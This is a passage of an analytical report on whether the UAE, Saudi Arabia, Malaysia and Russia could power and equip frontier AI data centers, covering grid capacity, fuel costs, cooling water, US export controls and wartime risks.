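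Summer peaks in Gulf electricity demand come mostly from air conditioning. The table assumes that the peak is 1.5 to 2 times the average load. This is a rough guess, but the conclusions would hold even if it were fairly far off.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly demand | 173 TWh | about 321 TWh |
| Average load | 20 GW | 37 GW |
| Summer peak (rough estimate) | 30–40 GW | 55–75 GW |
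| Yardstick site, share of yearly demand | 5% | 2.7% |
| Yardstick site, share of summer peak | 3.5–5% | 2–2.5% |
| Largest planned campus | 5 GW of IT power | 6 GW of IT power |
| That campus, share of yearly demand | 25% | 16% |
| That campus, share of summer peak | 18–23% | 11–15% |

Installed capacity, very roughly 50 GW in the UAE and 90 GW in Saudi Arabia, exceeds peak demand in both countries. Either grid could probably supply one frontier cluster with a few years' notice.

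The full campuses would be much harder to power. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the 5 GW campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. IT Business Net puts the figure at 30%, but it assumes that the chips run at full load all year, which they would not.

The UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, has four reactors of about 1.4 GW each. One reactor could supply Stargate UAE, but the 5 GW campus would need more than the whole plant. Barakah already supplies homes and factories, so if a contract assigned some of its output to OpenAI's chips, the UAE would have to replace that power, mostly by burning more gas.

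A data center's demand is fairly steady through the year. Many Gulf power plants sit idle in winter, and a data center could use them at little more than the cost of fuel. On an August evening, though, air conditioners are still running and solar output has fallen to zero, so the utility has to add enough dependable supply to cover those hours.

Abu Dhabi can add power without waiting for large gas turbines. In January 2025 its utility EWEC and the state energy company Masdar announced a plant with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, meant to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. Its announced cost was about $6 billion, roughly a sixth of the price of the cluster it could mostly supply. Saudi Arabia also plans to expand solar and wind, with a target of up to 130 GW of renewables by 2030, but it had built only a small part of that by 2025.

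A planning error may be a bigger danger than a physical shortage. In March 2026 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast that all UAE data centers would use just over 6 TWh in 2030, and EWEC has used a similar figure. IT Business Net calculates that Stargate UAE alone would use 7.2 TWh at 70% of full load. It argues that the forecast covers ordinary rack rental to banks and telephone companies. A utility that ordered transformers based on that forecast would run short several years later and have to wait behind other buyers for more.

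### Humain: gigawatts announced, megawatts running

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, set up the national AI company Humain in May 2025. Humain plans 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). The first target is larger than the government's 2030 target of 1.5 GW for the whole country.

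Saudi data centers had 467 MW of operating capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. Humain's share is smaller, because that total covers more than 60 facilities, many of which serve ordinary business customers.

Several projects are progressing, all far below a gigawatt. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that building has begun on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that DataVolt, the Saudi developer working with Humain there, is trying to shorten the building time for its $1 billion data center in the same development zone, NEOM. In October, Humain asked for bids on a 100 MW site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The estimated price of $1 billion for 100 MW equals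 $10 billion per gigawatt, close to the $12 billion that Epoch AI assumes for the building, land and utility works. Construction therefore does not seem to cost much more in Saudi Arabia than in the United States.

The 6 GW campus is at a much earlier stage. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain has chosen a contractor for the site's infrastructure under an "early contractor involvement" arrangement, in which a builder normally joins before the design is finished.

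| Step | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Saudi data centers | 467 MW | Operating (first quarter) |
| Loan for chips | 25 MW | Signed in November |
| Expanded order from Nvidia | up to 84 MW | First deployments planned for the fourth quarter |
| Oxagon, first phase | 100 MW | Under construction |
| Riyadh site | 100 MW, expandable to 200 | Out for bids |
| Loan for grid connections | up to 1 GW | Signed in November |
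| Humain's 2030 target | 1.9 GW | Announced |
| Humain's 2034 target | over 6 GW | Contractor chosen for site works |

The chip loan, the Nvidia order and the two 100 MW sites add up to at most 309 MW, and the total may be lower because some of the chips may be going into those two sites. Saudi Arabia added about 93 MW of data centers a year between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. Humain alone would have to add about 400 MW a year to reach its 2030 target.

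The two November loans suggest how the kingdom expects to close this gap. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations and lines that could serve 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will replace chips as the bottleneck.

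A simpler explanation is that the grid works are cheap relative to the site and take years to complete. They cost $373 million, about 1% of the $38 billion that a 1 GW site costs. Transformers take years to arrive, and according to IT Business Net the utility accepts a new load only after a feasibility study, a capacity review and substation work. In the first half of 2026 Saudi Arabia ran tenders for two substations and a supply point of 2,000 megavolt-amperes, enough for roughly 1.9 GW. A planner who expects to need a gigawatt in 2030 would order these parts first, regardless of what limited the program afterward.

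The chips are the expensive part. At Epoch AI's rate of $26 million per megawatt for servers and network, equipping the 25 MW that the chip loan is meant to fill would cost $650 million, more than twice the loan. The full 2030 target would cost about $72 billion, and the 6 GW plan about $230 billion, a quarter of the PIF's total assets.

Hancock quotes the adviser Kurt Davis Jr. saying that the PIF wants its companies to "reduce their draw on the sovereign". Humain is therefore preparing to sell shares to the public, aiming for 2029, and is seeking $2.5 billion from investors for data centers. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 66 MW. Humain could borrow against a large customer's contract, as American developers do, but it would first need to find such a customer. On these figures, money will probably limit the Saudi program before electricity does.

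### What the electricity costs an oil exporter

A Gulf government can sell power to a data center at a very low price because it owns the fuel. Using the fuel still costs the state the money it would have earned by exporting it.

Saudi Arabia burns crude and other oil products in some of its power plants, along with gas, and burns the most in summer. A barrel of crude holds about 1.7 megawatt-hours of heat. If an oil-fired plant turns 35% of that into electricity, supplying the yardstick site for a year would take:

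8.6 TWh ÷ 0.35 ÷ 1.7 MWh per barrel ≈ 14.5 million barrels, or about 40,000 barrels a day

At $80 a barrel, the state gives up about $1.2 billion a year in oil sales. If an efficient gas plant powers the yardstick site instead, it burns 1.7 billion cubic meters a year, worth about $600 million at a plausible export price of $10 per million British thermal units. This estimate fits the UAE best because it sells liquefied gas abroad, though it also imports gas by pipeline from Qatar. Saudi Arabia does not export gas, so it loses less revenue by burning it, unless the resulting shortage pushes another plant back to oil.

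For one cluster, the loss in oil exports is modest next to the $5.2 billion a year for servers and network. But if oil plants supplied all 6 GW, Saudi Arabia would burn about 240,000 barrels a day, worth about $7 billion a year. That loss, which would show up in the government's budget, is a reason to power the campuses with solar panels and batteries.

The calculation also shows why cheap energy is a weaker advantage than Gulf governments sometimes suggest. If a Gulf site got its electricity free while an American competitor paid $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, the Gulf site would save about $500 million a year, roughly a tenth of the yearly cost of its servers and network. Delivering the power on time would be worth more, but the Gulf states still have little record of doing so.

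### Cooling in 45-degree heat

Summer afternoons in Abu Dhabi can exceed 45°C. Liquid-cooled chips tolerate fairly warm water, but outside air alone cannot cool that water below the air temperature, so chillers have to run during the hottest hours.

IT Business Net reports that modern data centers in the UAE have a design PUE of about 1.18, which would be impressively low for such a hot climate. At that ratio, Stargate UAE's facility power would be 1.18 GW, well below the 1.4 GW yardstick. The 1.18 PUE is probably a yearly average, so 1.4 GW remains the safer number for sizing a substation.

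The site could save electricity with evaporative cooling if it had enough water. Removing 1.4 GW of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 50,000 cubic meters of water a day. Abu Dhabi has almost no rivers or rain and makes its drinking water from the sea. Its Taweelah desalination plant can produce about 909,000 cubic meters a day, so the site would use about 5.5% of that plant's output.

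Desalinating the water would take power equal to about half a percent of the site's load. Membrane plants use roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, so producing 50,000 cubic meters a day would take about 175 megawatt-hours, an average of 7 MW. Air-cooled chillers could add well over 100 MW to the site's load in the hottest hours. Where desalinated water is available, producing it and evaporating it for cooling therefore probably uses less power than air cooling.

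The saving would be smaller on the humid Gulf coast than inland. Epoch AI lists the type of cooling at G42's Stargate UAE as unknown.

### Who may receive the chips

All of the advanced chips in these plans are American designs, so the US government can decide whether they arrive by granting or refusing export licenses through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Washington had earlier restricted sales to the UAE because of the country's close ties to China, as The New Arab noted when the project began. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centers in the United States.

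According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42 or Oracle, or both, can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That many GB300 chips would use about 200 MW, so a 1 GW site would take about five years to fill at that rate.

Epoch AI nevertheless projects 1 GW by January 2028, about thirteen months after the first phase. If one year's allowance of 100,000 chips had to fill the remaining 800 MW, each chip would need to account for about 8 kW of IT power, four times as much as a GB300. Newer chips draw more power, but probably not that much more. Reaching 1 GW by then seems to require a larger allowance, or chips that American companies import under their own approval.

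In July 2026 BIS changed the rules in a way that could allow this. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts a list of approved recipients. The list names them without setting a yearly number of chips:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces, have no expiry date. The exemption leaves out state-owned companies and the government's contractors.
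- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42** lose their approval on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it or they "become U.S. companies" first.
- **Eight American companies** (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries have no expiry date.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the rule does not define what it means to become a US company. G42's executives seem to have taken the deadline seriously. Hancock, citing Bloomberg, reports that they have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake.

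This strongly affects whether Stargate UAE counts as a state AI program. If G42 sells, American owners would hold the chips, an American company would use them, and the UAE would provide the land, the power and much of the money. If G42 does not sell, it may need permission for every new shipment after April 2027. The government's own exemption would avoid this only if a ministry received and used the chips itself, and few ministries could run a 200 MW data center without contractors, let alone a 1 GW one.

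BIS can also change the rule quickly, because export rules of this kind are exempt from the usual notice and public comment. This one took effect on the day the government released it. Withdrawing it would block new chips but would not switch off those already installed. A site that cannot replace its chips falls behind within a few years, so the UAE is likely to be limited by its access to chips before it runs short of electricity.

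Saudi Arabia has less freedom than the UAE to buy advanced chips. It lacks the favorable status that BIS gave the UAE in July, and its buyers need a license for each purchase. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, an advisory firm, told Hancock that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. American customers may use much of Humain's capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW are for an unnamed US customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the whole order at about 27,000 chips, with the newest models due in 2027. Humain also has a framework agreement with xAI for 500 MW.

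Washington has begun to control the customers of Gulf data centers as well as their owners. A November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). G42's chief executive wants to export AI services, and the rule makes it risky to sell them to some of the largest buyers outside the United States.

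### The strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the March attacks damaged two sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. More than six months later, Amazon's website still listed its cloud services in the region as disrupted.

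In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that they claimed showed the site of Stargate UAE, and warned that it could be the next target. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. The site's location had not been public.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising the 5 GW plan. Work on the first phase continues, with some added protection. The rest will probably go to several sites around the country instead of one campus. Officials are also considering air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. They may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, in halls underground or inside the mountains of the northern emirates. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it reviews the project's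 details continually. Reuters could not find out what the changes would cost or how much they would delay the project.

Putting the halls underground would protect the chips, but cooling towers and chillers must release their heat into the open air, and the large transformers usually stand outside too. A drone that destroyed a few step-up transformers could stop a site for years unless the owner kept spares. The owner would do well to buy the spares early, even though they would sit unused in peacetime.

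Spreading 4 GW over several sites might let some of them connect sooner, because a few hundred megawatts are easier to fit onto an existing part of the grid than a few gigawatts. But each site would need its own substation, backup plant and guards, and training one large model across them would require fast links and software that can tolerate the distance.

The war has also made it harder to attract the foreign partners both countries depend on. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, called it an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe. Humain says its timeline has not changed. That may be true of its construction sites, but the company still has to raise most of its money, and investors can now see that a data center in Riyadh or on the Red Sea might need air defense. The higher cost of capital and insurance could delay the Saudi plans more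 than a shortage of electricity would.

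## Malaysia: large data centers on an ordinary national grid

Malaysia is closer to the typical mid-sized country than the Gulf states are. It exports gas but lacks a petrostate's wealth, its homes and factories already use most of what its power plants can reliably supply, and it can buy turbines from anyone. Yet the fifth-largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks is in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the overseas arm of the Chinese data center firm GDS, runs the site at Nusajaya, which has about 473 MW of IT power, roughly half that of a frontier cluster.

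### How Nusajaya grew

DayOne built the first three halls, totaling 69.5 MW, within 14 months. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) excludes them and counts only the second phase, where land clearing began in June 2023. It estimates that this phase had 50 MW at the end of 2024, then 240 MW in January and 473 MW in October 2026. On average, capacity grew about a quarter as fast as at Colossus 2, though most of it came in the last 21 months.

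The site holds Nvidia chips equivalent to about 584,000 H100s. It has more than seven times the compute of Huawei's Horinger on less than three times the power, because Malaysian sites could legally import chips that Huawei could not.

The October figure is less certain than the earlier ones because it is a projection from early April, when the last four buildings looked mostly complete. Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity. If the chips came late, the site could still be nearer 240 MW.

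### Why Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because a decade of building had strained its land, water and electricity. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the resulting investment in Johor at $35 billion. The investors include Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firms Tencent and Alibaba. DayOne's first data center in Singapore is only 20 MW, which shows the difference in scale between Singapore and Johor.

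Johor could take the overflow because it had cheap land and Malaysia had spare generating capacity. At the start of the decade, the peninsula's capacity exceeded its peak demand by roughly a third. In 2023 the state-controlled utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), also introduced a faster process that aimed to connect data centers in about a year, far less than the wait in Virginia or Europe. DayOne's *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* advertises "power-ready sites" and direct links to Singapore, so customers there barely notice that their servers are in another country.

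### What the utility has promised

Malaysian officials have given several figures for data center demand in 2026, and the largest is 17 times the smallest. The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026) reports the low figures, quoting the deputy prime minister. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) gives the approved capacity and the 2030 projection. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports the highest figure, which came from the investment minister.

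| Measure | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Power that data centers actually drew | 1.37 GW | August 2026 |
| Power they had contracted for | 2.35 GW | August 2026 |
| Their projected maximum demand | 8.39 GW | by 2030 |
| Supply that data center projects had won approval for | 12.3 GW | August 2026 |
| Combined maximum demand of 117 data centers | 23.5 GW | November 2026 |

The last figure is larger than the demand of the whole country, which the energy ministry expects to be 22.5 GW in 2027. It probably counts every project at its final planned size.

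The ministry expects data centers to account for 11% of demand in 2027, so everyone else would need about 20 GW. The research firm BMI expects Malaysia to have 33.3 GW of coal and gas plants in 2028. If the 8.39 GW were added to today's other demand, about 5 GW of that capacity would be left. If all approved projects together drew their full 12.3 GW, only 1 GW would be left, too little to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Hydroelectric dams and solar farms add some supply, but other demand will also grow.

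Much of the approved load may never appear. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators sign for more electricity than they need to lock in the price, because the possible profit outweighs the penalty for not using it. He also thought up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" after the latest American chip rules. He is one anonymous source. The gap between contracted and actual power use fits his account, but new sites also take time to fill, which would produce the same gap.

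If TNB builds plants and lines for 12 GW and only 4 GW of demand appears, its other customers may have to pay for the idle equipment. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* describes the same risk when operators commit for only a few years, since a power plant takes decades to pay off.

The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026) reports a forecast that doesn't match its headline. The ministry expects demand to reach 49.8 GW by 2050, with data centers at 21%, or about 10.5 GW. Data centers would add about 8 GW and everything else 19 GW. The 2050 forecast is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 8.39 GW for data centers by 2030, unless they nearly stop growing after that. Part of the difference arises because the sum of each site's maximum demand is normally higher than what the sites draw together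 in the peak hour.

### One frontier cluster in Johor

The yardstick site draws 1.4 GW, about as much as all of Malaysia's data centers drew in August. It would use 6% of national demand in 2027, compared with 3.5 to 5% of the summer peak in the UAE.

The yardstick site would be a far larger share of Johor's own peak. The state has about 12% of Malaysia's people, so its homes and factories probably need 2.5 to 3 GW, and its data centers add perhaps 1 GW. On that rough estimate, the site would equal a third to a half of the state's peak. Power plants elsewhere on the peninsula could generate the electricity, but TNB sized the lines into Johor for a much smaller load.

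### Lines, gas and prices

BMI expects those lines to be a tighter limit than generation. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) reports BMI's forecast that Johor's new data centers will need about 30 TWh a year by 2031, equal to three and a half yardstick sites. That would be 18% of the peninsula's supply, up from 6% in 2026, and more than 90% of the growth in generation over the period. TNB plans to spend 43 billion ringgit (about $11 billion) on the grid, but large projects typically take five to ten years.

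Malaysia must also fill a 9 GW gap in gas-fired capacity by 2032, officials said in September, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). *Electricity Demand by AI Data Centres and the Role of Nuclear Energy* (Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that the big turbine makers' order books are full until 2030. Plants whose turbines arrive in 2030 could barely meet the 2032 deadline, provided that TNB and the other generators have already reserved the turbines.

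They also need gas. Malaysia exports liquefied gas, but most of it comes from Sarawak, on the island of Borneo, and the peninsula already imports some of its gas. Sarawak's large hydroelectric dams are also separated from the peninsula by sea. BMI expects annual gas-fired generation to rise by 13.6 TWh between 2029 and 2031, which would take about 2.7 billion cubic meters of gas. A government can buy that much gas, but it would have to pay world prices.

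On November 30, Zulkifli (2026) reported in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* an assurance that Malaysia will have enough electricity for the next two years. A data center that applies for power now would probably need most of it after that period.

A new tariff schedule in July 2025 raised data centers' electricity bills, by roughly a tenth according to analysts' estimates. In November 2026 the government announced a separate wholesale market for the largest users, so that data centers would compete for power with each other rather than with households and factories.

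Some operators are looking for their own power supply. In September DayOne and TNB's generation arm began studying up to 1.5 GW of on-site generation for a new campus near Kuala Lumpur. With the IEA's margin of 30 to 70% extra capacity for off-grid sites, that could supply about 0.9 to 1.15 GW of facility power, or 0.6 to 0.8 GW of IT power. DayOne has also signed contracts for 1.5 GW of solar panels and 2.2 GWh of batteries. In Malaysia's cloudy climate the panels would produce a little over 2 TWh a year, about half of Nusajaya's use at a 70% load. The batteries would run Nusajaya for less than five hours, so it will still depend on gas and coal at night.

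### Water, protests and refusals

Johor has been stricter about water than about electricity. Its 19 operating data centers asked for 73 million liters of treated water a day, and the state approved 21 million, or 1.05% of its treatment plants' output, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) adds that the state denies that data centers caused the recent fall in reservoir levels, which officials blame on drought and El Niño. The denial is believable because the data centers' share of output is so small.

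A frontier cluster like the yardstick site would need about 50 million liters of water a day if it used only evaporative cooling, more than twice the allowance of all 19 centers. Late in 2025 Johor banned the two most water-intensive categories of data center, which can need as much as 50 million liters a day. The builder would therefore have to use air-cooled chillers or treated wastewater. The Chinese operator ZDATA says it uses only treated wastewater at its Johor site.

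The national government has since taken a similar position. In October the investment minister complained that states sometimes approve projects without considering the water supply (Alhadjri 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). A month later, the policy was to refuse any new data center whose owner cannot secure enough water without affecting households, according to Saidina (2026, *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup*).

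Power approvals have also tightened, with Malaysia vetting projects more strictly since 2024. BMI says operators must now show that they have their own power and water before they can connect. The policy is probably closer to case-by-case rationing than to the "national data center moratorium" that the developer Empyrion Digital described, as TechNode Global reported when Empyrion won approval for a Johor campus. Approvals of 12.3 GW are hard to reconcile with a moratorium, and a developer with a permit has a reason to exaggerate how scarce permits are.

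Residents have also begun to protest against a complex in southern Johor, the first protests of their kind in the country, and resistance there reached a critical point in February 2026. The property consultancy JLL nevertheless expects Johor's data-center capacity to grow eightfold, to 7 GW, once developers finish everything they have planned.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Foreign companies may own or use data centers located in Malaysia. At Nusajaya, DayOne owns the buildings, TNB supplies the electricity, and Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Another company could be using the chips.

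The Malaysian conglomerate YTL owns a data center building in Johor. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Speedmatrix, the local arm of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips there for Alibaba. In November, Washington put Megaspeed and six related firms on its trade blacklist because of the risk that they were diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users. Malaysia then told data center operators not to host the seven firms.

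The Malaysian government may not have known who the user was. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysian rules do not require data centers to name their customers, and that people in the industry believe that about half of the country's 1.4 GW of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for more information than the government does, and caps their Chinese business at 49%. Malaysia does not require a license to import chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips.

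Chinese companies have trained AI models in these data centers, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). They did not have to build a data center, connect it to the grid or get an import license. American rules had restricted chip sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad since 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated in May that the restriction applied wherever the firm was located. Chinese companies could avoid it by renting time on another company's chips.

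The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, closes much of that gap. It also generally requires an American license to send advanced chips to Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers and users headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Google, which plans to spend $15 billion in Malaysia over two years, can therefore bring in chips more easily than a Malaysian ministry could.

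Lenders reacted before the rule was out. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. YTL's power company lost an eighth of its market value within a week, although nothing about the grid had changed.

### A Malaysian program of its own

If the government took over a foreign cluster for its own use, it would get the buildings and perhaps the chips, which would keep working for a while. It would also lose the supply of replacement parts and new chips, and probably most other foreign investment in the sector.

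A cheaper method would be for the national government to make a data center's grid connection conditional on receiving a share of its computing. Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, already requires data centers to buy 30% of some inputs locally. Five percent of Nusajaya would be about 29,000 H100e, which would cost some $900 million to build. That would be useful for universities and a national language model but far too small to compete at the frontier, and the operator or its American suppliers could still cut off access.

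Building a full frontier cluster would cost $38 billion, or about 150 billion ringgit. That is more than a third of the federal government's yearly budget, and more than the 123.5 billion ringgit of investment that Malaysia approved across 86 data center and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. The government would also need an American license for the chips.

Electricity would be easier to arrange. In August data centers had contracts for nearly 1 GW that they were not using, and a government that controls TNB could reclaim some of it or move its own site to the front of the queue. The unused power is spread over many substations, so a single large site would still have to wait for new lines. But the cost of the chips, or the license for them, would probably hold up the state while TNB was still planning the route for those lines.

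## Russia: spare power far from its data centers

Malaysia can buy foreign chips and turbines but has to stretch its grid to power the chips. Russia has enormous reserves of gas and coal and a power system about six times the size of Malaysia's, but Western governments have banned sales of advanced chips and large turbines to it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### One frontier cluster on the Russian grid

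Russian power plants have an installed capacity of roughly 270 GW, and national demand peaks at about 170 GW on the coldest winter days. The yardstick site would raise that peak by 1.4 GW, or less than 1%. It would use 8.6 TWh a year, also less than 1% of the country's annual consumption of roughly 1,200 TWh.

The same site would be a heavier load for a single region. The regional figures below come from www1.ru's *Mining, AI, and Data Centers Begin to Compete for Electricity in Russia*, and the reactor total comes from the World Nuclear Association's *Russia* (2026).

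| Compared with | Size | Yardstick site's share |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, all of Russia | about 270 GW | 0.5% |
| Winter peak, all of Russia | about 170 GW | 0.8% |
| Nuclear plants | 29.8 GW | 4.7% |
| Record load, central grid | 43.3 GW | 3.2% |
| Record load, Moscow and its region | just over 21 GW | 6.7% |

Russia's installed capacity exceeds its peak demand by 100 GW. Much of that surplus is unreliable or far from the country's data centers, but a site matching Colossus 2 would need little more than 1% of it. If the site used chips like Huawei's, it would need 3.3 GW, which is still only 2% of the national peak.

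### What the data centers use now

In January 2026 the grid operator told the state news agency TASS that data centers and crypto miners had about 4 GW of connected capacity in 2025, up from 3 GW a year earlier. They used about 2% of Russia's electricity, most of it for mining. By September the Energy Ministry put the total at about 5 GW, according to ServerNews' *Минэнерго России предложило строить ИИ ЦОД в Сибири* (2026).

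A deputy energy minister estimates that Russia's data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mining, have about 1.7 GW of power capacity, and the consultancy NF Group estimates 1.8 GW. The government expects their consumption to grow at least 2.5-fold by 2030, to 2.5 GW, which implies that they use about 1 GW today. The Energy Ministry forecasts 15.3 GW within five years, about six times that 2.5 GW, but its forecast probably includes miners and every project that has requested a connection.

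Only a small part of that 1 GW serves AI. The internet company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sberbank develop the country's main AI models. Yandex's three supercomputers and Sberbank's best one run on Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL. By the companies' own specifications, these four machines have about 4,600 A100s, which equal roughly 1,500 H100e and need 4 to 5 MW to run.

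bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, citing the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, reports that thousands of servers with embargoed chips were also smuggled into Russia in 2024. Three thousand servers with eight H100-class chips each would hold 24,000 chips, provide about 2% of the compute of Colossus 2, and draw about 35 MW. The true number of servers could be two or three times higher, but AI would still use only about a tenth of the power that Russian data centers draw.

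### No room around Moscow

About 75% of Russia's commercial data center capacity is in the Moscow region, where the customers, engineers and main internet exchanges are. TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026) reports that new power connections there have become almost impossible to get and that approval often takes more than a year. According to bne IntelliNews, utilities refuse new data centers because they lack capacity.

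Companies that applied early for grid connections are better off than newcomers, who have to wait. Data centers already take up about 1.3 GW of the central grid's capacity, and projects with another 1.6 GW have connection agreements. If all of them are built, data center load on the central grid will more than double.

The government's power-sector development plan projects a deficit of 1.6 GW in Moscow in 2030 and 4.2 GW in 2042. One frontier cluster would nearly double the 2030 deficit. Officials are discussing a rule that would make data center owners help pay for new lines and reserve plants, but it would not shorten the wait for equipment.

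### What a move to Siberia would take

Siberia has the power that Moscow lacks. Its five largest hydroelectric dams, on the Yenisei and Angara rivers, have a combined capacity of about 24 GW. Aris (2026), in *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*, reports electricity prices of $0.045 to $0.065 per kilowatt-hour in the special economic zones of the Far East, and air cold enough to cool servers for eight or nine months of the year. At those prices, electricity for the yardstick site would cost about $390 to $560 million a year.

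Siberia's cold climate is worth less than its cheap power. If the cold lowered the average annual PUE from 1.4 to 1.2, the site would save about 1.2 TWh a year, worth some $70 million. Siberian summers are warm, so the site would still need a substation nearly as large.

The Energy Ministry now recommends Siberia for AI, reasoning that training a model does not require fast responses to users. But it prefers small sites, because it says it can connect a 30 MW data center quickly, while one of 200 to 300 MW needs much more grid construction. The yardstick site would need as much power as 47 of the 30 MW data centers.

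Siberia nonetheless already has large single loads. The aluminum smelters at Bratsk and Krasnoyarsk each make about a million metric tons a year. At 15 megawatt-hours per ton, each draws about 1.7 GW around the clock, more than a frontier cluster. The government could have power in a year or two by shutting part of a smelter and using its substation and lines. The 8.6 TWh would otherwise make about 570,000 tons of aluminum, worth $1.7 billion at $3,000 a ton, or three or four times the electricity bill. The smelter town would also lose jobs.

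A crackdown on illegal crypto mining may also have left spare power. Aris reports that it freed 1.5 to 2 GW in Siberia and the Far East. The government banned mining in the south of the Irkutsk region in 2025 because the local grid was short of power, so some of the freed electricity probably just covered that shortage.

Only a few gigawatts can flow between Siberia and the rest of the country, so it is easier to move the computers than the electricity. The site would need these things from outside:

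- **Transmission lines.** A site close to a dam might need only tens of kilometers of high-voltage line, plus a substation. Farther away, the line could take longer than the building.
- **Fiber.** A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 5,000 km or so from Irkutsk to Moscow and back, which chatbot users would hardly notice. One 100-gigabit link can carry a petabyte of training data in under a day.
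- **Staff.** Building would take several thousand workers, and running the site a few hundred. Novosibirsk and Krasnoyarsk have universities and over a million people each, but the war and emigration have left the whole country short of skilled labor.

The Stolypin Institute, a Russian economic think tank, proposes a network of several data centers in eastern Siberia, each up to 200 MW. Seven at full size would match the yardstick site, though the network would suit separate customers better than one large training run.

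### Power plants Russia can build itself

If the grid cannot serve a site, the owner could run gas turbines, as SpaceXAI did in Memphis. Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund, said in November that waits for gas turbines worldwide had reached four to five years, according to RBC's *Дмитриев назвал ограничения для роста числа ЦОДов в мире* (2026). The leading makers will not sell to Russia, so a Russian site would have to use domestic turbines or buy foreign ones through intermediaries.

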